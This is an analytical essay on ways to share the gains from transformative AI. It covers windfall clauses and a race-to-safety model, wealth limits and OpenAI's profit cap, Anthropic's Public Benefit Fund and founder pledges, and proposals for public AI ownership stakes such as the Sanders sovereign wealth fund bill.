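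Investors might also put their money into rivals that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay its donations in shares and issue new shares that rank ahead of the donated ones. But if new investors bear part of the cost, they will still prefer a rival. If they bear none of it, the clause covers a smaller part of the firm each time it raises money. A firm that had sold nine tenths of itself to exempt investors would be sharing only a tenth of its windfall. It would be better for all the leading firms to sign together.

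### When rivals would sign together

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use game theory to work out when competing firms would agree to share windfall profits. They build on an earlier model of a race to develop transformative AI. Each firm has a capability, which is its speed if it takes no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from that speed. The fastest firm wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

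The winner's prize is worth 1 if there is no disaster. A losing firm then gets 1 − e, where e measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If every firm knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

lead ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead leaves little room for caution, and there is even less when the others badly want to avoid losing.

Now suppose all the firms promise that the winner will donate a share τ of the prize. Let d measure how bad they think it is for the money to go to those causes, again compared with a disaster. Winning and losing become more alike, and e shrinks to

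e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

With a lead of 0.2, e at 0.5 and d at 0.2, a leader without a clause chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the winner has to donate half the prize, safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and a loser's from 0.2 to 0.47. Everyone gains because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize.

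Under the clause Bova and colleagues propose, no firm is bound until every competitor has signed, so signing first carries no disadvantage. They find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. In their standard case, with two firms that do not yet know who is ahead, both would agree to donate the whole prize if d were no more than about 0.4. With five firms, their formula raises that limit to 0.67. The firms would then give everything to causes they liked less than a rival's victory, because without an agreement they would have so little chance of enjoying any prize.

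The model gives much less support to the function in the Windfall Clause. When a firm's profits equal 2% of gross world product, that function takes about a tenth of them, and in the example a pledge of a tenth would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.4 to 0.44. Firms would have to give up far more than O'Keefe and colleagues ask to make the race much safer.

Bova and colleagues also make the doubtful argument that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement once they learned who was ahead. A leader whose lead is at least e would choose full safety anyway, so a clause takes part of its prize and gives it nothing in return. In the standard two-firm case, the lead is that large 56% of the time. Courts would therefore have to enforce the agreement against the leader, the firm with the most power to resist. The agreement would also fail if a single serious competitor refused to sign,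 and getting them all to sign would be hard when they are in both the United States and China.

### Gains that never appear as profit

A firm can share the benefits of AI by charging less, but a rule based on profit would not count this as sharing. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) models a company with a monopoly on an AI that can do a human job at half the cost. To make the most profit, the company would at first charge about 32% more than the AI costs to run, and eventually 50% more as workers moved to other jobs. If it were willing to give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for the economy as a whole, it would charge only about 15% more at first and 20% more later.

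They conclude that such a firm usually serves the public best by not using its market power. In the first few years, however, a firm that cared mainly about protecting workers would charge even more than a profit-seeking one, to give workers time to adjust. They do not discuss windfall clauses, but their figures show what a profit trigger can miss.

Suppose the AI costs 50 to run, and the firm cuts its price from 75 to 60. In their model, sales nearly double, the firm's profit falls by 22%, and the gain to buyers rises by 56%. A firm that had been earning $1.6 trillion a year would now earn $1.25 trillion, just below 1% of gross world product. The firm would look less generous judged by its donation, which would fall from about $76 billion to $11 billion, even though its customers would gain about $1.35 trillion.

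By cutting its price, the firm gives up $350 billion in profit but saves $64 billion in donations, so the clause makes the cut slightly cheaper. The more serious difference between a price cut and a donation is that a lower price helps people and businesses in proportion to how much AI they buy, while distributors can send a donation to people who buy none. A firm could reasonably ask for its low prices to count in its favour, but they can't replace payments to people too poor to be its customers.

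### Taxing AI as a harvest

Korinek and Lockwood treat windfall clauses as a way to prepare for transformative AI, alongside public wealth funds and plans to give everyone shares in AI companies. Such measures cost little if AI falls short of expectations and pay out more if it transforms the economy, so they are useful insurance while the outcome is uncertain. They also say these measures avoid the harm of taxing ordinary returns on investment. That is fair for public shareholdings, but a clause that counts all profit avoids the harm only if firms can deduct what they invest.

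Another proposal is to tax companies when their rate of return passes a threshold. This would track windfalls more closely than a threshold based on the size of profits, since even a very large profit may only repay a company's funders.

For the more distant future, Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital, produce nearly everything and reinvest most of it. Taxes on wages and people's spending would then raise little, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Taking too much now slows its growth and shrinks later harvests, but taking too little deprives people today for the sake of a future that may not need it.

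With log utility, the best yearly rate is

1 − β,

where β is how much people value well-being next year compared with the same well-being this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. This is a share of the capital itself, including that year's growth, and not of profit. Suppose the AI systems have capital of 100, which grows to 120 in a year. The government takes 4.8, nearly a quarter of the growth, and leaves 115.2. A rate of 10% would raise 12 in the first year, but the capital would grow by only 8% a year instead of 15%. After about fourteen years the lower rate would be raising more money each year, and it would do so from then on.

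Patient people should therefore take less. With log utility, people who did not discount the future would take almost nothing and wait for ever. This problem disappears if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. At η = 2 and the same growth, the best rate is about 11%, or about 9% with no discounting, because people will be much richer later and need the money more now.

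The harvest has no trigger or cutoff. The government takes the same share every year, however rich people become, even at η = 2, where total utility has an upper limit. This is because each further unit still does people some good, and Korinek and Lockwood give no weight to the AI systems' own use of it. The government would have a reason to stop if AI systems had welfare that mattered, or if people stopped benefiting from more consumption.

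## Limits on what founders and investors keep

A ceiling limits how much an owner may keep, unlike windfall clauses and taxes on AI capital, which set how much the owner must hand over. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, has done the most to defend a ceiling on individual wealth, a view she calls limitarianism.

### Two arguments for a limit on wealth

*Having too much* (Robeyns, 2017) sets the limit at the amount a person needs for a fully flourishing life and treats anything beyond that as surplus. Robeyns argues that in today's world a limit is necessary to protect political equality and meet urgent needs. This is a more modest claim than some philosophers' view that great wealth is bad in itself.

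The argument from democracy is that very rich people can turn money into political power. They can fund candidates, buy newspapers, pay for research that suits them and threaten to move their investments abroad. Robeyns doubts that restricting donations while leaving fortunes alone would be enough, because much influence passes through friendships and private conversations that no law on donations can reach.

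The argument from unmet needs is that surplus money does not help its owner flourish but could lift others out of poverty or pay for unfunded work on shared problems. In *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?*, Robeyns (2019) gives climate change as an especially urgent example of such a problem.

Studies of the very rich can't show that surplus money does nothing for its owner, but the case for redistributing it doesn't depend on that claim. The $400,000 a year that $10 million can earn is about 300 times the extreme poverty line, so at η = 1 another dollar would do about 300 times as much good for someone living on that line. This is a strong reason to redistribute the money, but it also applies, less strongly, to someone with $1 million, so a sharp limit at $10 million needs a further reason.

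The argument from needs would no longer apply if nobody had urgent needs and no shared problem lacked money, which a large AI windfall could conceivably bring about. The argument from democracy would still apply, because influence depends on having more than other people do. For the same reason, the argument doesn't fit well with a limit based on flourishing. $10 million wouldn't buy much influence if everyone had that much, while $1 million might buy a great deal in a poor country. A limit meant to protect democracy should probably be a multiple of what ordinary people own.

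### Where to draw the line

Robeyns calls the limit the riches line, as a counterpart to the poverty line. She and four colleagues tested whether people recognise such a line in a survey of the Dutch public, published in 2021. They described families living in increasing luxury, with details of their homes, cars, holidays and savings. Nearly all respondents judged that some of the families had more than anyone needs. Far fewer wanted the government to enforce an upper limit.

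The survey suggests that the idea of having too much makes sense to most people, which helps answer the objection that there is no line between enough and too much. It doesn't show that taking the surplus would be right, and most respondents did not conclude that it would be. Dutch respondents were judging by Dutch living standards, so people elsewhere or in a much richer future would presumably put the line in a different place.

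In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, Robeyns suggests that governments aim to keep anyone from holding more than about 10 million euros, pounds or dollars. She also proposes an ethical limit of about 1 million, which people in countries with good public services should observe voluntarily. Critics call any such figure arbitrary. She replies that societies already use many such lines, including poverty lines, and can settle the exact figure through public debate, based on the line's purpose.

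That answer deals with the vagueness of the line, but it does less to explain why the duty should jump there from giving up nothing to giving up every further dollar. A person with $9.9 million would owe nothing under the rule and a person with $10.1 million would owe $100,000, though their lives and influence hardly differ. A tax that rose gradually with wealth would avoid the jump. Robert Huseby makes a broader objection in a chapter of *Having Too Much* (Robeyns, 2023). He argues that limitarianism adds little to existing philosophical views, because concern for people who lack enough and about the effects of inequality already explains why the rich should give up money. If he is right, the riches line is a practical tool for policy and shouldn't be treated as a separate principle of justice.

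### What a wealth limit does to incentives

If the state takes everything above a line, people near the line have little financial reason to earn more. Suppose entrepreneurs would earn 100 above the line if taxed at 70%, but nothing if taxed at 100%. The 70% rate would raise 70 and the 100% rate would raise nothing, so a strict ceiling would defeat the aim of paying for urgent needs.

Robeyns accepts this, though she adds that people also work for the challenge, out of commitment to a cause, or to win the respect of others. If the aim of the limit is to meet needs, she says, governments should choose the tax rate that raises the most money, even if that leaves some people above the line. If the aim is political equality, lost revenue matters much less, and a rate of 100% could still serve that aim by keeping fortunes small.

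Her reply about motives is more convincing for work than for investment. A scientist may enjoy solving a hard problem whatever it pays, but few people enjoy risking their savings for nothing. An investor with $5 million might be able to put $1 million into an AI start-up, with a one-in-ten chance of getting back $26 million. Without a limit, the investment returns $2.6 million on average. With a wealth limit of $10 million, the investor can gain at most $5 million. A one-in-ten chance of gaining $5 million doesn't make up for a nine-in-ten chance of losing $1 million, so the investor would refuse, despite being far below the limit.

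A society with such a limit could still fund risky projects by pooling small amounts. If a thousand people each put in $1,000, a success would pay each of them $26,000 and bring few of them near the limit. Pension funds already invest this way. But early-stage investment today relies a good deal on rich individuals, and AI developers raised much of their first money from people who would already have been above Robeyns's line.

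### A limit on return is a different idea

A cap on returns limits how much an investment can pay out, whereas limitarianism would limit a person's total wealth. The usual argument for a cap is that investors need enough profit to justify their risk but have no special claim to more.

Suppose a pension fund with a million members and a billionaire each invest $10 million in an AI company, and each stake grows to $1.5 billion. The fund's gain is about $1,500 per member, too little to bring anyone near the riches line. Under limitarianism, the fund would keep its gain and the billionaire would lose nearly all of theirs. A cap at 100 times the original investment would take $500 million from each, which is $500 per member of the fund.

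How high a cap on returns needs to be depends on a project's chance of success and how long investors must wait to be paid. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, an investor who requires 10% a year for ten years could accept a chance of success as low as about 2.6%, assuming success paid the full amount allowed. With a cap of 9 times, the chance would have to be at least 29%. A fair cap should therefore fall as a project becomes safer, regardless of how wealthy its funders are.

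### OpenAI's hundredfold cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and found that it needed far more money for computing than donors would give. In 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investment, and called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own everything above it (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, a limit OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected lower multiples in later rounds.

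In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. If that stake returned 150 times its cost, or $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If it returned 99 times its cost, the nonprofit would get nothing from it.

A hundredfold return, about 58% a year over ten years, is very high even for a risky start-up. The cap was meant for the unlikely case in which OpenAI built something worth more than any company in history, and critics said at the time that it would never matter. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. In that case the cap would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also controlled the partnership, and only board members without a financial stake could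 vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

The hundredfold cap applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not in the first group. OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor concerned. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits now", apparently for new investors. OpenAI had promised to lower the cap, which fits the principle that lower risk justifies a lower return.

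The next reported change was an increase in the cap of 20% a year, starting in 2025. According to the same post, The Information and The Economist both reported it in 2023, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it. A cap of 100 times the investment would become 120 times after one rise, 144 after two and about 173 after three. In the example of the $10 million stake, three rises would eliminate the nonprofit's $500 million.

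Raising the cap somewhat over time is reasonable, since investors who wait longer need a larger total return. If they require 10% a year, raising the cap by 10% a year would keep the deal roughly the same for them, while raising it by 20% a year makes the deal steadily better. No large company grows by 20% a year forever, so a stake still under its cap in 2025 might never have reached it.

### What replaced the cap

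Altman announced the end of the cap in a letter to employees in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AI developer might dominate, but no longer made sense in a world with many strong ones. OpenAI would move to an ordinary structure where everyone held shares.

This reasoning is only partly convincing. If competition keeps profits modest, a cap on extreme returns will rarely take anything from investors, so keeping it costs them little. But competition does make it harder for a capped company to raise money, because investors can choose a rival without a cap. The Japanese investment group SoftBank had made part of a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on the restructuring.

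OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, employees and other investors held the rest, and none of the shareholders' holdings had a cap.

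The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain further shares on set terms. It takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI called the additional equity significant but did not give its size in the announcement. A tenfold rise in the share price from October 2025, when the company was valued at about $500 billion, would bring its valuation to around $5 trillion, or more if it sold new shares along the way.

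Whether the foundation gained or lost from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that all the capped investors and employees together could have taken, and V the total value to be divided. Under the cap, the nonprofit would receive

V − C,

or nothing if V is below C. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26 × V. The cap is better for the nonprofit only if V is more than C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. If V is ten times C, the cap gives it 90% of the total.

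Since OpenAI negotiated the caps privately, outsiders don't know C. The foundation gave up most of any enormous windfall in return for a large share of any ordinary success. That could be a sensible trade for a charity that wants dependable income, but it removed the feature designed for transformative AI. The warrant restores part of that feature, though outsiders can't measure how much. It also has a cutoff, so a rise of 9.9 times brings the foundation no additional shares.

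The change came around the time the cap might have begun to limit returns. If OpenAI's first backers invested at a valuation of $3 billion, which is only a guess, their stakes would have grown a hundredfold once the company was worth $300 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. Investors valued it at that level in spring 2025.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, announced a Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund would hold 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Many technology companies promise their executives more shares as the company's value rises, and Anthropic presented the fund as a way to direct such equity to the public.

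The announcement did not define "every 50% increase." If each step is half of the starting value, a tenfold rise contains eighteen steps, and the fund could receive 36% in additions plus its original 5%, for a total of 41%. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the company must grow to 1.5 times its starting value, then 2.25 times, then 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6. The sixth step, at 11.4 times, is beyond a tenfold rise, so the fund could receive only five additions, for a total of 15%.

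The second reading is correct. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later, and it quotes the rule. The board "may, in its discretion" issue up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the initial public offering price. The quoted rule doesn't limit how many times the board can do this.

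Anthropic (2026) set the offering price at $83, so the first milestone is $124.50 and the fifth is about $630. For a milestone to count, the shares must have closed above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the board issues the new shares must also be above it. Trading began on 19 November, so the fund can't receive its first addition before the spring of 2027.

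Even 15% is slightly too high. The fund receives newly created shares, which increase the total number, so each addition raises its stake by a little less than two percentage points. If s is the fund's stake before an addition of 2%, its stake afterwards is

(s + 0.02) ÷ 1.02.

Five additions raise the fund's stake from 5% to about 14%. The same correction reduces the 41% to about 33%. The original 5% stake has already shrunk to about 4.6% because Anthropic sold new shares in November.

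At the offering price, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion, or less than $9 for each person in the world. If the share price rose tenfold, the board made all five additions and Anthropic issued no other shares, the fund would be worth roughly $2.3 trillion, or about $280 a person. That would be a one-time payment, and the fund would have to sell all its shares to make it. The fund does not have to pay people equally. Anthropic says possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

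The fund's value depends on Anthropic's. If another company's AI replaced most workers and Anthropic lost its customers, the fund would be worth least when those workers most needed it. Smaller stakes in all AI developers would therefore insure workers better than a stake in one.

### Who controls the fund

Anthropic owns all of the fund and set it up as a limited liability company instead of a charity, which lets it move between different kinds of giving. Token Runner reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's board will decide what the fund pays out until the board approves a separate governance structure, and that the fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. The announcement said that 5% would be committed subject to a stockholder vote, but the filing says that Anthropic has contributed the shares and doesn't mention a vote.

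Under complete ownership, shares in the fund still belong to a company that Anthropic's shareholders own, so the shareholders have not yet given anything up. Anthropic doesn't count these shares as outstanding in its accounts. The public gains, and the shareholders bear a cost, only when the fund gives the shares or the proceeds to someone outside.

Whoever controls the board therefore controls the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shareholders elect the other three, but a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of that vote through a single share. Ordinary Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9%, and the Class N shares held by partners such as Amazon and Google carry no vote on these seats. Investors who bought shares in November can't choose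 a director without the founders' agreement.

This arrangement makes the board more likely to be generous, since most directors answer to trustees who would gain nothing from refusing to add to the fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. The directors could point to that duty if shareholders complained about an addition. But nobody outside the company can compel them to add to the fund, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

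### The founders' pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they own about 240 million shares each. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $19.9 billion. The seven pledges together are worth about $112 billion, the figure Canelakes (2026) also gives in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

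About half of Anthropic's employees have made pledges too, and the company matches them with shares at up to three for one. The fund, the founders' and employees' pledges, and the matching shares together come to roughly 20% of the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund makes up 5% and the founders' pledges about 8%, which leaves around 7% for the employees' pledges and the match.

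These promises are very large compared with what billionaires have given in the past, but they still leave each founder about 48 million shares, worth nearly $4 billion at the offering price. That is about 400 times the $10 million limit that Robeyns suggests. A percentage pledge doesn't cap what a founder keeps, so if the share price rose tenfold, a founder who had fulfilled the pledge would have about $40 billion.

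The founders can also change their minds, as the words "voluntary, revocable" in Canelakes's headline indicate. A founder gives up nothing by making such a promise, and keeping it becomes harder as the sum grows, though breaking it publicly would damage the founder's reputation.

The pledges do still less to answer the argument from democracy. The founders' special share has no claim on profits and carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many ordinary shares they give away. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share's votes are cast. The founders would also choose which causes receive their donations. Limitarians who worry mainly about poverty might accept this if the founders chose well, and perhaps even prefer it to a tax whose revenue a careless government would waste. Those who worry about political equality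 would object that a few people were still deciding how to spend over $100 billion on public purposes.

### Hard caps and rising stakes

The next table compares three rules for a company that starts out worth 100. Under the first, investors may keep up to 1,000 and a public fund owns everything above that. Under the second, the fund has a fixed 26% of the shares. Under the third, the fund starts with 5% and receives every addition that a rule like Anthropic's allows. The table assumes that the share price moves in line with the company's value.

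| Company's value | Fund's share under a hard cap of 1,000 | Fund's share with a fixed 26% | Fund's share with a rising stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 260 | 140 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 346 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 | 2,360 |

The hard cap collects nothing from a tenfold rise and nine tenths of the total from a hundredfold one. The rising stake comes close to the fixed 26% in this table but never reaches it. It grows slowly because each further 2% requires another 50% rise, compounded on all earlier growth. A rule of this kind shares some of an ordinary success, but shareholders still keep most of an extreme one.

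A hard cap and a rising stake also differ in who pays. A hard cap costs investors nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well, and then it takes everything above the cap. With a rising stake, each step slightly dilutes every shareholder, including employees and people who bought at a high price the week before. A holder whose shares would have gained 50% gains about 47% after a 2% addition to the stake. After five additions, the other shareholders own about 9% less of the company than they otherwise would.

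Once a hard cap takes effect, existing investors get nothing from further growth. If the company is worth 1,000 and could spend 50 on a project that adds 200, those investors have no financial reason to approve it. The company could still raise the 50 from new investors with a separate cap. If that cap were twice their investment, they would take 100 of the gain and leave 100 for the fund. OpenAI's practice of negotiating a cap with each new investor allowed this. The problem hardly arises under a rising stake, because shareholders keep most of every further gain.

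A weaker appetite for growth can be an advantage when the technology is dangerous. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and its managers consider a reckless gamble with a 10% chance of making it worth 15,000 and a 90% chance of ruin. Without a cap, the gamble is worth 1,500 on average, and well-diversified investors would favour it. Investors who can't keep more than 1,000 would refuse, because they would be swapping a certain 1,000 for a 10% chance of the same amount. A rising stake wouldn't stop them, because they would still keep about three quarters of the 15,000 if the gamble succeeded. But the cap has this effect only when the company is already near it. An investor whose investment has tripled, and whose return is capped at a hundredfold, has almost the same appetite for risk as an ordinary shareholder.

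OpenAI's experience is the best evidence on how long a hard cap lasts. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it might change its methods "as the world changes", and it abandoned the cap within about six years. A hard cap is valuable to the public only when it would take a great deal from investors, which is also when investors have the most to gain from removing it. OpenAI's investors also had a strong bargaining position because the company needed more of their money. The nonprofit's board could legally have refused to remove the cap, but refusing could have left the nonprofit with a majority claim on a company that had run short of funds.

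A stake that grows in steps takes less from investors at any one time, so they have less reason to fight it. But Anthropic's board can decline to issue the additional shares without breaking a contract or asking a regulator. The 5% already in the fund is more secure than the later additions, though it would be safer with an owner outside the company. OpenAI's foundation has that advantage, since its shares belong to a charity that state attorneys general supervise. Anthropic could strengthen its plan by transferring the shares to an independent body and making each addition compulsory once the share price passes a milestone.

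## State ownership stakes and sharing between countries

Anthropic's directors decide whether its public benefit fund grows. A government can act without their agreement by taxing an AI company's profits or passing a law that gives the public some of the company's shares. In 2026, American politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump favoured taking shares. A fixed public shareholding has no target at which it stops, so it brings in the same fraction of the gains whether the people who benefit are destitute or already rich.

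### Taxes and shares

A profit tax and a shareholding can bring a government the same amount of money. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 and pays out everything left after tax. America's 21% corporate tax gives the government 21, the same as a 21% stake would pay if the company were untaxed. If the government taxes the company and also owns half of it, it gets the 21 in tax plus half of the remaining 79, for a total of 60.5.

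Owning shares and taxing profits differ most when a company is valuable but not yet very profitable. Half of Anthropic's shares would be worth about $1.1 trillion at the early December price, while a tax on this year's profit would raise very little. Shares also give their owner a claim on profits that the company reports in other countries, which a national tax often misses, and they usually carry voting rights. But the share price could collapse, and a government can't spend shares unless it sells them or the company pays dividends.

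A state ownership stake puts no upper limit on what households receive, but it doesn't guarantee them a decent income. In the earlier example, ten households need 4 units each a year. If the state owns half of a firm and divides the income equally, a profit of 1,000 gives each household 50 units, and a profit of 2,000 gives each 100. A duty to meet the target would have ended once each household had 4. But if the profit is only 10, each household gets half a unit.

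### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced on 18 June as bill S. 4825. Its sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the government, would hold half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year.

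A company would pay by creating new shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the fund, halving existing shareholders' stake in the company. The Senate bill requires the fund to get half of every class of shares, so special voting shares like those held by Anthropic's founders would not protect the founders' control. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google or Amazon, would have to split off the AI part within 90 days.

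The trigger has little to do with a windfall. It is 1/6,400 of the threshold that O'Keefe and colleagues use as a guide, which is 1% of gross world product. It is also based on sales instead of profit, so it includes companies that have never been profitable, as Reason (2026) points out. It creates a much steeper cliff than the single profit threshold discussed earlier, because a company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake. Start-up investors would expect to lose half their holding in a successful company, so if they needed it to return 26 times their money, its value would have to grow 52-fold.

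Although Sanders describes the tax as a one-time payment, a company that later issued more shares, including shares for its staff, would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth 1,000, and the company wants to raise 100 from new investors for a project. If the project is worth what it costs, the company will be worth 1,100. The fund will hold 550 and the new investors 100, leaving the existing private shareholders with 450, down from 500. They break even only if the project is worth 200, twice its cost.

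This problem doesn't arise when a company pays for a project out of profits or with a loan, because the fund then bears half the cost. But AI developers have raised much of their money by selling shares. The fund could solve the problem by paying the same price as everyone else for its additional shares.

### A thousand dollars each

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, puts the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. This comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American. The money would go toward direct payments and giving everyone "a decent and dignified standard of living", including health care, education and housing.

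That standard of living is a target, but the bill does not make it a cutoff, so the fund would keep its shares and income after every American had reached it. Reaching it would take a long time. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would have to be worth about $272 trillion, nearly forty times its starting value, to pay each American $40,000 a year. Growing to that size would take about 75 years if its shares returned 10% a year, or about 26 years if they returned 20%.

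The fund could also struggle to raise cash for payments. The bill would not require it to sell shares, and growing AI companies tend to reinvest instead of paying dividends. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is $68 billion a year. The fund could use its votes to demand dividends, which would slow the companies' growth, or sell shares, which would gradually reduce its 50% stake.

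Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. That is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares. But the fund would also lose value and its annual payments would fall, leaving families that had come to rely on them with less money.

Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* doubts that such a fund could make up for lost jobs, because American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. The first year's $350 billion would replace about 3% of that. This slightly understates what the fund could pay, since AI companies would become more valuable if their products replaced workers. Suppose wages fell by $3 trillion and a third of that became AI companies' profits. At twenty times earnings, the companies would be worth $20 trillion more and the fund $10 trillion more.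 The fund could then pay out another $500 billion a year, a sixth of the lost wages. The rest of the gain would go to private shareholders and to the businesses that cut their wage bills.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders released it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

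### Smaller stakes from the companies and the White House

Two months earlier, OpenAI had suggested a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, an idea included in its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The full paper, as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, has the fund investing both in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. This would spread the risk more widely than Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies. The paper leaves open who would pay for the fund, and OpenAI calls all its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

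OpenAI also wants governments to rely more on taxing capital. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes its suggestions, which include higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income, and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". Under another proposal, cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once the disruption from AI passed a set threshold. This support could shrink again when the disruption eased, so it would follow need much more closely than a shareholding does.

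Sam Altman has separately proposed two ways to fill a public fund. One is an annual levy on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years, half after 27 and, without a limit, eventually nearly all of it. His other proposal, as Prospect reports it, is for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each to give 5% of their shares to an American fund. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation, its 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $9 annually.

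Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has concentrated on taxes. In a 2025 interview with Axios, he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of what an AI company earned each time someone used its models. At Anthropic's present revenue, the tax would raise about $2 billion a year from the company, or $6 per American. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues more broadly for progressive taxation, either of everyone or of AI companies in particular. He warns other billionaires that they will get a badly designed tax if they don't support a well-designed one.

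In June President Trump announced plans to meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public". Fortune reported that he wanted the government to take shares in AI companies, but the White House had not disclosed how many, or what it would do with them. His cabinet seemed to disagree about the method. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Bessent's plan would divide the wealth among individuals, who could presumably spend it as adults, rather than keep it in common.

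### A fund for a country without a leading developer

Britain can't copy Sanders, because most of the companies it would want a share of are American. IFOW's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) calls Britain's problem different from America's and "more hazardous". In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, looks for something else Britain could trade. He proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure or data helped create private wealth.

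Electricity is the clearest example. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the British grid, and some companies face a wait until 2033. The government could speed up a connection in return for a stake in the data centre. Byrne's shorter article, *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026), also lists planning permission, research funding and government contracts as public contributions.

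The argument gives Britain a fair claim to part of the value it helps create, but Britain can't collect much more than a quick connection is worth to the company. If Britain asks for too large a stake, the company can build in France. The data centre may also be the less profitable part of the business, since the developer whose model runs there could be earning its profit in California.

Byrne's political case rests on a May poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London. It found that 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. About half expected AI to increase inequality. These answers show that people distrust how the gains are likely to be divided, but not whether they would prefer a public fund to, say, higher taxes or cheaper electricity.

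### The state as owner and regulator

Critics of the Sanders bill worry more about the fund's voting power than about the payments. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and use its shares to elect as many directors of each company as they could. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* predicts that companies would start competing for political favour, and that suppliers would care more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products.

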